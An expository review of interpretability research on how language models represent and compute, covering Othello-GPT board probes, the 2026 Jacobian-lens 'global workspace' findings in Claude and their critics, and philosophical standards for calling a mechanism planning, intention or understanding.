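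Claude's method of addition can be called a heuristic rather than an algorithm because it may not work for long numbers. The school method of carrying works for numbers of any length, whereas combining an estimate with a last digit works only if the estimate is accurate to within about ten. On long sums, a model that used only an estimate and a last digit should get the last digit right more often than the middle digits. Using a memorised table does not make Claude's method a heuristic, since the school method also relies on a table of single-digit sums.

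### A board inside the network

The Othello dispute has gone through more rounds of experiment. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours, which depend on the earlier moves.

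In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data contained only the names of squares, such as E3, and nothing about the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games could not explain this, because a copy trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

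The network could still have relied on correlations between moves without tracking the board. To check, Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Non-linear probes were wrong on 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% for the same type of probe on a network with random weights.

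They then altered the network's activity until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when its activity was left unchanged. On boards that legal play cannot produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Correlations learned from real games should help little on such boards, so this is strong evidence that the network uses information about the board to choose its moves.

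Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was non-linear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this depended on the labels. Linear probes for black and white had reached only 75% accuracy, but linear probes for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99.6%. A disc is black if it is the current player's and black is to move, or if it is the opponent's and white is to move. A linear probe cannot compute this XOR-type combination from ownership and turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same representation in terms of "yours", "mine" and "empty".

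Nanda and colleagues could also change a square by adding a single vector at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors per board, about as good as the earlier, more complicated method. The result strengthens the case for an internal board, because a linear probe is much less able to compute the board itself. It also illustrates their warning about "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white seem natural to a spectator, but the network does not need a separate method for each colour because the rules treat both players alike.

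In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the evidence by training seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" and strong similarities between the board features of different models. This makes it unlikely that the board representation is peculiar to one network, but it does not show how the networks compute the board or whether their predictions always depend on it.

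### Shortcuts late in the game

If the network works out the board and then reads off the legal moves, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues themselves found that this order was often reversed from about move 30, halfway through the game, and increasingly so as the game went on. The same trend appeared when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made each move legal.

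They suggest that the network may use simpler circuits late in the game. Few squares are empty by then, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may do well without the full board. But changing the board representation after move 30 still changed the moves as expected, with 0.112 errors per board compared with 1.988 without the change. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of computing the same moves, as Claude does in the Dallas example. They also suggest that early layers may make a quick guess, which later layers correct using the board.

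In 2024, researchers studying how Othello-GPT computes the board found many local rules. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule is specific to those squares and is sometimes wrong, for instance when the discs on B4 or C4 have not changed hands. Later layers usually correct the mistake. Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a more compact algorithm alongside them.

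This finding is compatible with an internal board, since many of the rules write to the board representation or read from it. It does challenge the idea that the network applies one general procedure everywhere, but that idea was perhaps too demanding. A person would update the board after every move, and Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer that did the same would need about 60 layers, one for each move, whereas Othello-GPT has eight. A network that has to do so much in parallel is likely to contain many local checks whether or not a short description covers them all, so finding such checks is only modest evidence against a systematic method.

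*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) combines the two descriptions, with "world model" referring to the network's information about the board and "rules" to how neurons process it. In its account, the network first updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The paper describes individual neurons with decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests. To judge whether the trees use relevant information, it compares them with probes for the state of each square, the discs that have just changed colour and the square just played.

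### Does the network use the board to learn something new?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose a test that does not look inside the network. If a network has learned to think of an Othello game as a series of boards, then it should learn new tasks about Othello in terms of boards as well. Their method has four steps:

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
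2. Retrain the network on a small number of games with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other games.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the predictions for pairs of games.

Two games can reach the same board through different moves, and a network that learns in terms of boards should then make the same prediction for both. If the boards differ, its predictions should often differ as well. Vafa and colleagues define one score for each requirement:

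respecting the board = P(same prediction, given the same board)

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same prediction, given different boards)

Both are necessary because a network that always predicts 1 would satisfy the first but fail the second. In the reported results, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The researchers compared networks that had learned to predict Othello moves with networks that started from random weights.

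| Architecture | Respecting the board: random start | After Othello training | Distinguishing boards: random start | After Othello training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Training on Othello made all five architectures worse at telling different boards apart, though it made all but the transformer better at treating identical boards alike. The networks were more likely to make the same prediction for two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues retrained networks to output the board, the predicted boards were often wrong in some squares but still implied the correct legal moves. They conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to find legal moves.

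They found a larger gap in a transformer trained on planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), but after they retrained it to predict gravitational forces, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems.

The Othello result may be compatible with a linear probe that reads 99.6% of squares correctly, although the two appear to conflict. Vafa and colleagues point out that probing cannot show which of several readable descriptions a network uses. Li's and Nanda's interventions do address that question, but only for the original task. All these findings could hold if the network keeps the full board in its middle layers to find legal moves, while brief retraining draws mainly on the legal moves that its later layers have already computed.

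The random labels may also be a harsh test. They can give opposite labels to boards that differ in a single disc, and a network that represents the board perfectly might still tend to treat similar boards alike. The researchers also retrained networks on simpler tasks, such as predicting which colour had more discs, and the architectures that scored better on the random labels tended to do better on these tasks too. So the random-label scores seem to measure something relevant to learning about the board, even if a low score does not prove that a network fails to represent it.

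| Result | Claim it removed or weakened | How researchers restated the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves after an opening left out of training (Li and colleagues) | The network memorises games | It may rely on correlations between moves |
| Changes to the internal board change the moves (Li and colleagues) | The board is readable but unused | The network has a world model, stored non-linearly |
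| Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" (Nanda and colleagues) | The representation is essentially non-linear | The world model is linear, relative to the player |
| Legal moves that appear before the board (Nanda and colleagues) | The network always derives moves from a finished board | It has several circuits, some of them simpler |
| Local rules in single neurons (2024) | One general procedure computes the board | Many heuristics compute the board |
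| Retraining with random labels (Vafa and colleagues) | A network that has a board will use it for any new task | The network learns in terms of legal moves |

Defenders of the heuristic account can no longer say that Othello-GPT only memorises games or never uses its internal board. It is also no longer safe for defenders of the world-model account to assume that one compact procedure produces the board, or that the board guides everything the network learns. Part of the remaining dispute is about whether the term "world model" should apply only to something that is useful for new tasks. Another part could be tested by retraining Othello-GPT to output which colour has more discs, then changing the colour of one disc in its internal board when the count is close. If the retrained network uses the board for the new task, its answer should change when the altered disc changes which colour has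 more.

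## The 2026 claim that language models have a global workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a July 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words, call up on request and reason with, alongside much more processing that it cannot use in these ways. The Othello researchers disagreed about how far a network uses its internal board, but they agreed on what a board was. The workspace claim is harder to test because its framing comes from a contested theory of the human brain.

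### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for recognising faces or keeping balance, which work in parallel and outside awareness. A person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them, including the processors for speech and planning. The workspace can hold only a little information at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, summarise the neuronal version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In that version, neurons with long-range connections keep the selected information active through recurrent loops, in which signals return to the areas they came from.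 Entry is marked by ignition, a sudden rise in activity about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus. When a stimulus is at the threshold of awareness, ignition happens on some trials and not on others, and intermediate levels of activity are rare. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), ignition by one target may also stop a second from igniting, which is how the theory explains some failures to notice things.

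Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, which means being available for reasoning, action and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on phenomenal consciousness.

### The Jacobian lens

To find representations that Claude could put into words, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream affects what the model says later. The table of all such effects, from every coordinate at layer ℓ to every coordinate at the last layer, is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts, over each position t where a change could be made, and over the same and later positions t′ where it could have an effect:

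J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses this average in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

Here norm, W_U and softmax are the model's usual last steps. They normalise the vector, convert it into token scores, and turn those scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity at layer ℓ makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8".

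Averaging is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from the use of that word in one context, but it also makes the lens approximate. A Jacobian describes small changes around one particular state, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that this description need not hold for an average over many states. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) interprets the readout as an expectation over the outputs the model may produce next. The lens also has one direction per token, so it lists "prompt injection" as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one attempt to overcome this limit.

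A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors could add up to almost any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activity patterns that combine only a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They then split any activity into a J-space component, the closest such combination, and a remainder.

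In most of the experiments, the researchers swap one word for another. They measure how much of each word's vector the model's activity contains, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. If "spider" lay along the first axis and "ant" along the second, the state (4, 1, 7) would become (1, 4, 7). When the researchers swap "spider" for "ant" in this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "6" instead of "8".

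### What the experiments found

The lens looks for directions that influence speech, so some effect on speech was expected. The researchers derived concept vectors without using the lens, for instance by averaging the model's activity on prompts that imply China without naming it. They then swapped either only the J-space component of each vector or only the remainder. More surprisingly, swapping only the remainder had little effect.

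| What was swapped | Item the model says it thought of: new item reaches the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space activity held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance in the first experiment and about 10–15% in the second. The last row suggests that the remainder has most of its effect by changing the J-space at later layers. Another test addressed the worry that the vector for "spider" already contains some "8". Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

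A swap from France to China can change the model's answers about a country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, features this example. Across 16 such questions, covering countries, months, animals and number words, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was barely present in the J-space, so the model may use other representations for those concepts, or the lens may represent them poorly.

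One example concerns rhyme planning. Sonnet 4.5 follows "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" appears in the lens at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, as backward planning requires. But the researchers made the swap at every position, so the example does not show that the model keeps the plan at the newline.

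### Spanish, French and automatic processing

The theory also predicts that routine processing can happen without the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and, on the tokens of the question that followed each one, swapped the model's representation of the passage's language for that of another language. With "Spanish" swapped for "French", the model labeled a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

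"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a readout alone would not have shown in which tasks the model used it. The swap did not change the passage itself, so the result shows only that the model did not need the altered content to continue in Spanish. Other changes to the J-space might still affect the continuation.

In a second experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width while no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there, and a swap there changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

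The broadest test removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, except vectors for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage, while summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

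Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a loss of flexible reasoning, but the ablation also impaired performance on TriviaQA, a quiz that tests factual recall, and they list one-step recall among the automatic tasks. The model mostly chooses or copies an answer in the unaffected tasks and produces one in the impaired tasks, which could explain part of the difference. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for language models, as independent of the J-space. The finding that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would then be true by definition. Testing the prediction requires classifying the tasks before the ablation.

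### From a privileged set to a workspace

The experiments show that a small part of Claude's activity has a disproportionate effect on its reports and on some of its reasoning. Calling this part a global workspace adds the claim that it forms a single system that selects and distributes information. In the external commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study AI consciousness, separate three claims. The weakest is that the model has a privileged set of accessible representations. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms by which they enter it and influence the rest of the network. The third is that the stream has the structure described by global workspace theory.

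They consider the evidence for a privileged set strong and the evidence for a stream suggestive. The lens could find one group of representations that serves arithmetic and another that serves creative writing even if the two worked through separate mechanisms, because both affect future words. Wide influence is also weak evidence of a shared system, because the lens selects directions that are likely to have large effects. They also distinguish the J-space from the "W-space", which is the model's real workspace, if it has one. The W-space might represent a sheepdog or a dog-as-agent without having a token for either.

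The table lists what the theory requires, combining their conditions with those of Dehaene and Naccache.

| Property | Status | Evidence in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Contents can be reported | Shown | Swaps change what the model says it is thinking of |
| Routine processing works without it | Shown for some tasks | Fluent Spanish and line breaks survive swaps |
| Contents serve many different tasks | Partly shown | One swap can change several kinds of answer, but often fails |
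| Limited capacity | Partly shown | About 25 active vectors; about six unrelated words from a list |
| Selection by the task and by current contents | Partly shown | Instructions and questions change what appears, by an unknown mechanism |
| Ignition | Partly shown | The model settles abruptly on one reading of a blended word |
| Broadcast to the whole system | Partly shown | Unusually strong connections to MLPs and to some attention heads |
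| Specialised modules | Absent | The experiments identified none |
| Recurrent loops | Absent within one pass | Layers and generated text may do similar work |

The evidence for broadcast includes an experiment as well as the connections themselves. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that copy J-lens vectors between tokens most strongly and faithfully. Switching these heads off reduced the rate at which the model reported an artificially injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues still want evidence that such heads carry most of the J-space rather than fragments of it. It is also unclear what "broadcast to the whole system" would mean in a transformer, which has no separate modules.

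### Dehaene and Naccache on ignition and recurrence

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They find close parallels to their own model in reportability, selectivity and wide connections, and are struck that the structure emerged from training without anyone designing it. But they write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". Ignition is the workspace's sudden response in a brain as a stimulus gradually gets stronger, while the response in early areas should grow gradually.

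Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment on this while the commentary was being written. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space starts to carry coherent content, the activity stayed near the pattern for one country and then switched sharply to the other as the proportions changed. With the most ambiguous blends, the model settled on one country for some sentences and on the other for the rest.

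Dehaene and Naccache accept that these findings point towards all-or-none representation. But the same switch occurs in the model's activity as a whole. The J-space makes up less than a tenth of that activity and differs only in sharpening somewhat sooner. A network that sorts its inputs into categories would show much the same pattern even without a workspace.

They were also concerned that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. A later experiment reduced the discrepancy. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point across the middle layers, and one or two at a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only the first few. The J-space was therefore probably representing the category, and many of its 25 vectors may represent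 aspects of one idea.

The lack of recurrence is a difference that more data of this kind cannot remove. A transformer passes information through its layers once for each token, so nothing within a pass corresponds to a loop that sustains a thought. Dehaene and Naccache name two possible substitutes: successive layers can carry out successive steps, and the model takes the text it has written as input. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) takes a similar view. It calls the result a direct instance of the theory's workspace but notes that a single pass does not establish recurrence.

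They proposed further tests based on research on people, and two have given early results. In one, the first word of a sequence determines the last, and the number of distracting words between them varies. Ablating the J-space impaired the prediction when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent, much as people need awareness to learn a link across a delay. In the other, Claude read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and had to name something else of the same kind. Ablating the concept in the earlier workspace layers made the model wrongly name that concept about five times as often, but barely affected its ability to name it when asked to. Both experiments could have produced evidence against the workspace account, so they are more informative than further demonstrations that the J-space affects speech.

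### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, prefers the term "cognitive space" for a working memory that stores intermediate results during a forward pass. He is convinced that this space exists and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. He expects the lens to help auditors more with generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour than with confirming them. He gives no strong opinion on whether the space is analogous to a global workspace.

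With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to compute the lens. He considers the core claims replicated, though the results were uneven.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Naming an item the model is thinking of | Swaps had a weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
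| Intermediate concepts in another language | Replicated |
| Division of the layers into blocks | Similar but less clean, with four or five overlapping bands |
| Two-step factual questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the final answer worked better |
| Rhyme and arithmetic | Not replicated |

As Nanda says, the failures may come from mistakes or a weaker model. The two-step result matters more for the interpretation. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first identify France and then look up its capital. Alternatively, "champagne" might activate a general representation of Frenchness, which combines with a direction for capital cities to give Paris. In that case, "France" and "Paris" would share much of their representation, so swapping either could change the answer even if the model never used France as an intermediate step. The earlier effect of intermediate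 swaps in Claude is evidence against this second account. It remains a good explanation for Qwen, and Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy to distinguish the two accounts.

### Criticism and later tests

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the whole approach in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*. He argues that a method based on the words a model is disposed to say measures reportability, and that the paper drops most of global workspace theory's other requirements. Ignition then means only that the model commits to an interpretation, and broadcast means only that later layers use reportable information. If a theory identifies consciousness with what a system can report, and researchers also use reports as evidence of consciousness, no result could contradict the theory.

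This is a serious problem for using the J-space as a test of consciousness. It is less damaging to the functional findings, because a model need not reason with the representations it can report. When Claude adds two numbers, for example, it describes carrying the 1 but uses a different method. The remainder could have driven the two-step answers, and the Spanish continuation could have changed to French, but neither happened.

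Hoel's other objection is to the paper's division of layers. The paper's clearest picture divides Sonnet 4.5 into an early block, a workspace and a late "motor" block that prepares the next word. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they drew the late boundary partly after the fact, and that some models show a more gradual transition. Hoel cites an early outside analysis of open models that found no sharp three-part structure, and Nanda's less tidy bands partly support this. A workspace could exist without sharp boundaries, but the three blocks are poor evidence for one if they appear clearly in only one model.

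A later paper, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), also reports a case in which the J-space had little or no effect. Swapping a model's full state at one position lowered its acceptance rate from 0.467 to 0. Swapping only the J-space component left the rate between 0.450 and 0.467, whether the researchers allowed 5 vectors or 200, while swapping the remainder had the same effect as swapping the full state. This reverses the pattern in Claude's two-step questions. Gurnee and colleagues allow for computations outside the J-space, so one such case does not refute them, but they have no rule for predicting which tasks will need the J-space. Without such a rule, any exception can be called automatic after the fact, so exceptions cannot count against the claim.

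*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reran eleven kinds of intervention from the original study on three models. Which interventions worked varied with how the model had been trained, not with its size. Looped transformers run their activity through the same layers repeatedly, which gives them some of the recurrence that Claude is thought to lack. Content persisted from one loop to the next, but an intervention written in the coordinates of one loop's lens did not. Adding loops therefore did not simply supply what the theory requires and Claude is thought to lack.

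### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

Some of the open questions are ordinary cases of transient underdetermination. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment on ignition in which a model that accepts images receives a picture at many levels of contrast. If they are right about what a workspace does, J-space activity should jump at a threshold while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. Recording the remainder at the same layers would help show whether the jump is specific to the J-space. *The Ignition Index* (2026) proposes a measure of such transitions, which researchers could use to compare transformers with architectures that lack attention's all-to-all routing.

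Experiments can also test whether the accessible representations form one stream. If they share a limited capacity, a demanding task that fills the J-space should keep out unrelated concepts, whatever the task is about. Gurnee and colleagues found some interference of this kind between mental arithmetic and holding a concept in mind. If arithmetic and creative writing instead use separate mechanisms, they should interfere with each other much less than two arithmetic tasks do.

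A third experiment could show whether later steps use what the J-space contains. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built a small language model whose modules can communicate only through a workspace. Suppose that in one story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu insert the second story's message about who has the football into the first story, then ask where the football is. The receiving module answers "room" if it ignores the message, "kitchen" if it just passes on an answer worked out elsewhere, and "hospital" if it combines the message with Bill's location in the first story. The model answered "hospital" in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the inserted message.

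He and Wu also compared two models that differed only in their training data. Accuracy, ablation and ordinary patching gave the same results for both, but the transplant showed that one passed on answers while the other combined information. These are small systems with a workspace built in, so the results are not evidence about Claude. But the same design would be a better test of Claude than the champagne question. If the story appears only in the prompt, "Bill" has no learned connection with hospitals, and nothing plays the role that a general association with Frenchness could play in the champagne question. Researchers could swap "Jeff" for "Bill" in Claude's J-space on the tokens of the question. If Claude then answered "hospital", that would be strong evidence that it looks up a location using the swapped name.

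These experiments cannot settle whether passing information through successive layers counts as recurrence, or whether a system without modules can have global broadcast. Butlin and colleagues do not object to the term "global workspace" and think some of the theory's requirements may apply only to human brains. Someone who insists on every requirement can accept the same data and still deny that Claude has a workspace.

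The findings also don't settle whether language models are conscious. For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of information just means that it has entered the workspace. Butlin and colleagues call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced, but remain highly uncertain about subjective experience. It might require a living body, or some other condition that the theory could leave out because all humans meet it. Both positions predict the same J-lens readouts and the same effects of every swap.

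## When a mechanism counts as planning or reasoning

"Planning" and "reasoning" raise the same difficulty as "global workspace". Even if researchers had traced a mechanism completely and agreed on every part of it, they could still disagree about whether the model plans. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that authors in different disciplines use psychological terms differently, and that their often unstated background assumptions determine which evidence they treat as relevant.

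### Four standards for planning

Researchers have applied at least four standards to planning. The weakest is decodability, under which a model plans if a probe or similar tool can read a future word from its activity. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, several earlier studies relied on this standard, including one that decoded the topic of a paragraph the model was about to start. Forward planning also requires the representation to cause the future word. Backward planning further requires the same representation to shape the words leading up to it. Search, the most demanding standard, requires the system to represent more than one course of action, work out where each would lead, and choose by comparing them.

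Hanna and Ameisen first describe planning as reasoning about which actions to take, and in which order, to reach a goal. Neither of their two conditions, forward planning and backward planning, requires a model to compare routes, although their description sounds closer to search.

A blog post, *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review*, lists other ways that uses of "planning" vary, such as how far ahead the model looks, how specific the plan is and whether the model writes it down. Two others are relevant to search: how many options the model considers and how many steps depend on one another. The post's closest examples to search come from networks that play games. In a chess network, particular later moves seem to affect the choice of the current move. Looking ahead alone is not search, because a network could follow a single promising line of play without comparing it with alternatives.

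Whether a mechanism counts as planning depends heavily on the standard used, as Hanna and Ameisen's finding about "accountant" shows. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B writes "an" and then "accountant".

| Standard | Finding | Does the model plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Features for "accountant" are active at "is", before the model writes "an" | Yes |
| Forward planning | Steering with such features often makes models write the planned word | Yes |
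| Backward planning | Zeroing the features makes "an" less likely; strengthening them makes it more likely where the model had failed | Yes, for words that need "an" |
| Search | The experiments did not show the model comparing nouns or articles | Not shown |

People who give different answers in the last column can agree on everything in the middle one.

The conclusion about backward planning has held up under some scrutiny. One objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, with nothing in between to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the model also picks the right verb in "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and the number hardly form a single word. In another test, steering with the noun features often produced the noun but seldom an article. This suggests that the features promote "an" only when something else in the prompt calls for an article.

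Evidence of search, by contrast, might show that features for "accountant" and "bookkeeper" are both active, along with the article each requires, and that the model's choice depends on comparing "an accountant" with "a bookkeeper." It would not be enough to show that suppressing one noun makes the other more likely, since any two outputs compete for probability.

Written reasoning comes closer to search. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents changed their preferred action 6.0 times on average before settling on one, typically around the middle of their reasoning. Before they settled, 68% of the sentences were about reading the situation, compared with 29% afterwards. Some of the changes may therefore reflect new information rather than a comparison of options.

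### Is the right causal organisation enough?

Functional accounts define a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, an intention to say "accountant" is any state that arises from a description of an accountant and leads to "an" and then "accountant". If a state in Qwen-3 does this, anyone who denies that it is an intention has to name something that human intentions have and this state lacks, and explain why the difference matters.

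Andreas (2022) made an argument of this kind in *Language Models as Agent Models*, before anyone had traced these circuits. On this account, a language model can infer what the writer of a text is probably trying to do, and its representation of that aim then influences the next words much as a person's communicative intentions do. Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), thought that models with many layers probably do a form of implicit planning.

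The argument covers only as much of the role as a model reproduces. The philosopher Iwan Williams compared two kinds of representation in language models with five properties of human intentions. One kind was the output features in circuits such as the one for Claude's couplet. The other was function vectors, which researchers obtain by averaging and adding the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a task. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise the results:

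- **Direction.** An intention has the function of making the world match its content. Both kinds plausibly do.
- **Distance.** It can concern distant outcomes. The evidence reaches at least ten tokens ahead.
- **Abstraction.** Many different actions can satisfy it. Both kinds qualify.
- **Commitment.** It ends deliberation and resists reconsideration. This is doubtful, because words the model does not choose still influence the line.
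- **Planning.** It fits together with other intentions. The representations constrain one another only partly.

The abstract on PhilPeople calls the overall result mixed. Friedman and Duede question the objection about commitment because people often carry out Plan A in a way that keeps Plan B open, so the continuing influence of a second rhyme could indicate good planning. The rabbit couplet only partly supports this idea, because "habit" acted as a fallback for "rabbit" only when the rest of the line was fixed.

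Andreas's argument also leaves open whose plan it is. A novelist who writes a poisoner's letter has to represent the poisoner's plan, and this shapes every sentence, but the novelist isn't planning to poison anyone. A defender of the functional account can answer that the novelist does plan the sentences, which is all a claim about word choice requires. The distinction matters more for predictions about other conversations. Changing the prompt to suggest a different author should remove a plan that belongs to an imagined author, but not one that belongs to the model.

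Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that to have a mind, a system needs dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They think language models have the representations, but leave open whether the models' dispositions are robust enough. Identifying the circuit a model uses on one prompt does little to answer that question, because a disposition concerns what the model would do in many situations.

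### Tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz assume that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects, rather than setting a single threshold.

Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. The main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and its strongest activations occur only for that bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said that it was the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact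 circuit that links them. The evidence for it includes grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training data, then abruptly begins to get new cases right. The network's internal complexity usually falls at the same time.

These findings are a good answer to the view that language models only count which words follow which. They are weaker against someone who thinks understanding also requires, for example, having seen a bridge. Such a critic can accept all the circuit findings and still reject Beckmann and Queloz's opening assumption that understanding consists in grasping connections. Their conclusion is best read as the claim that these circuits are evidence of understanding if that assumption is true.

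The tiers imply different predictions, however, so they are more than labels. Qwen-3 could have a separate link to "an" from each noun that needs it, or one general rule for nouns that begin with a vowel sound. Suppose a prompt introduces the invented word "orlimer" as a job title for people who mend clocks, without using an article, and ends with "Someone who mends clocks is". A general rule should produce "an", but the separate links would not include one for the new word.

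### What fixes the content of a state

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to identify a system's propositional attitudes, states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. A list of active concepts isn't enough. A model with active features for "kill" and "humans" might represent an instruction to kill humans or one not to. Even if researchers identify the complete proposition, the model could believe it, want it or merely suppose it. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

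To compile such a log, researchers need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers finds that most theories rely on information (what the state correlates with) or use (what it causes the system to do). Probes mainly measure information, and steering mainly tests use.

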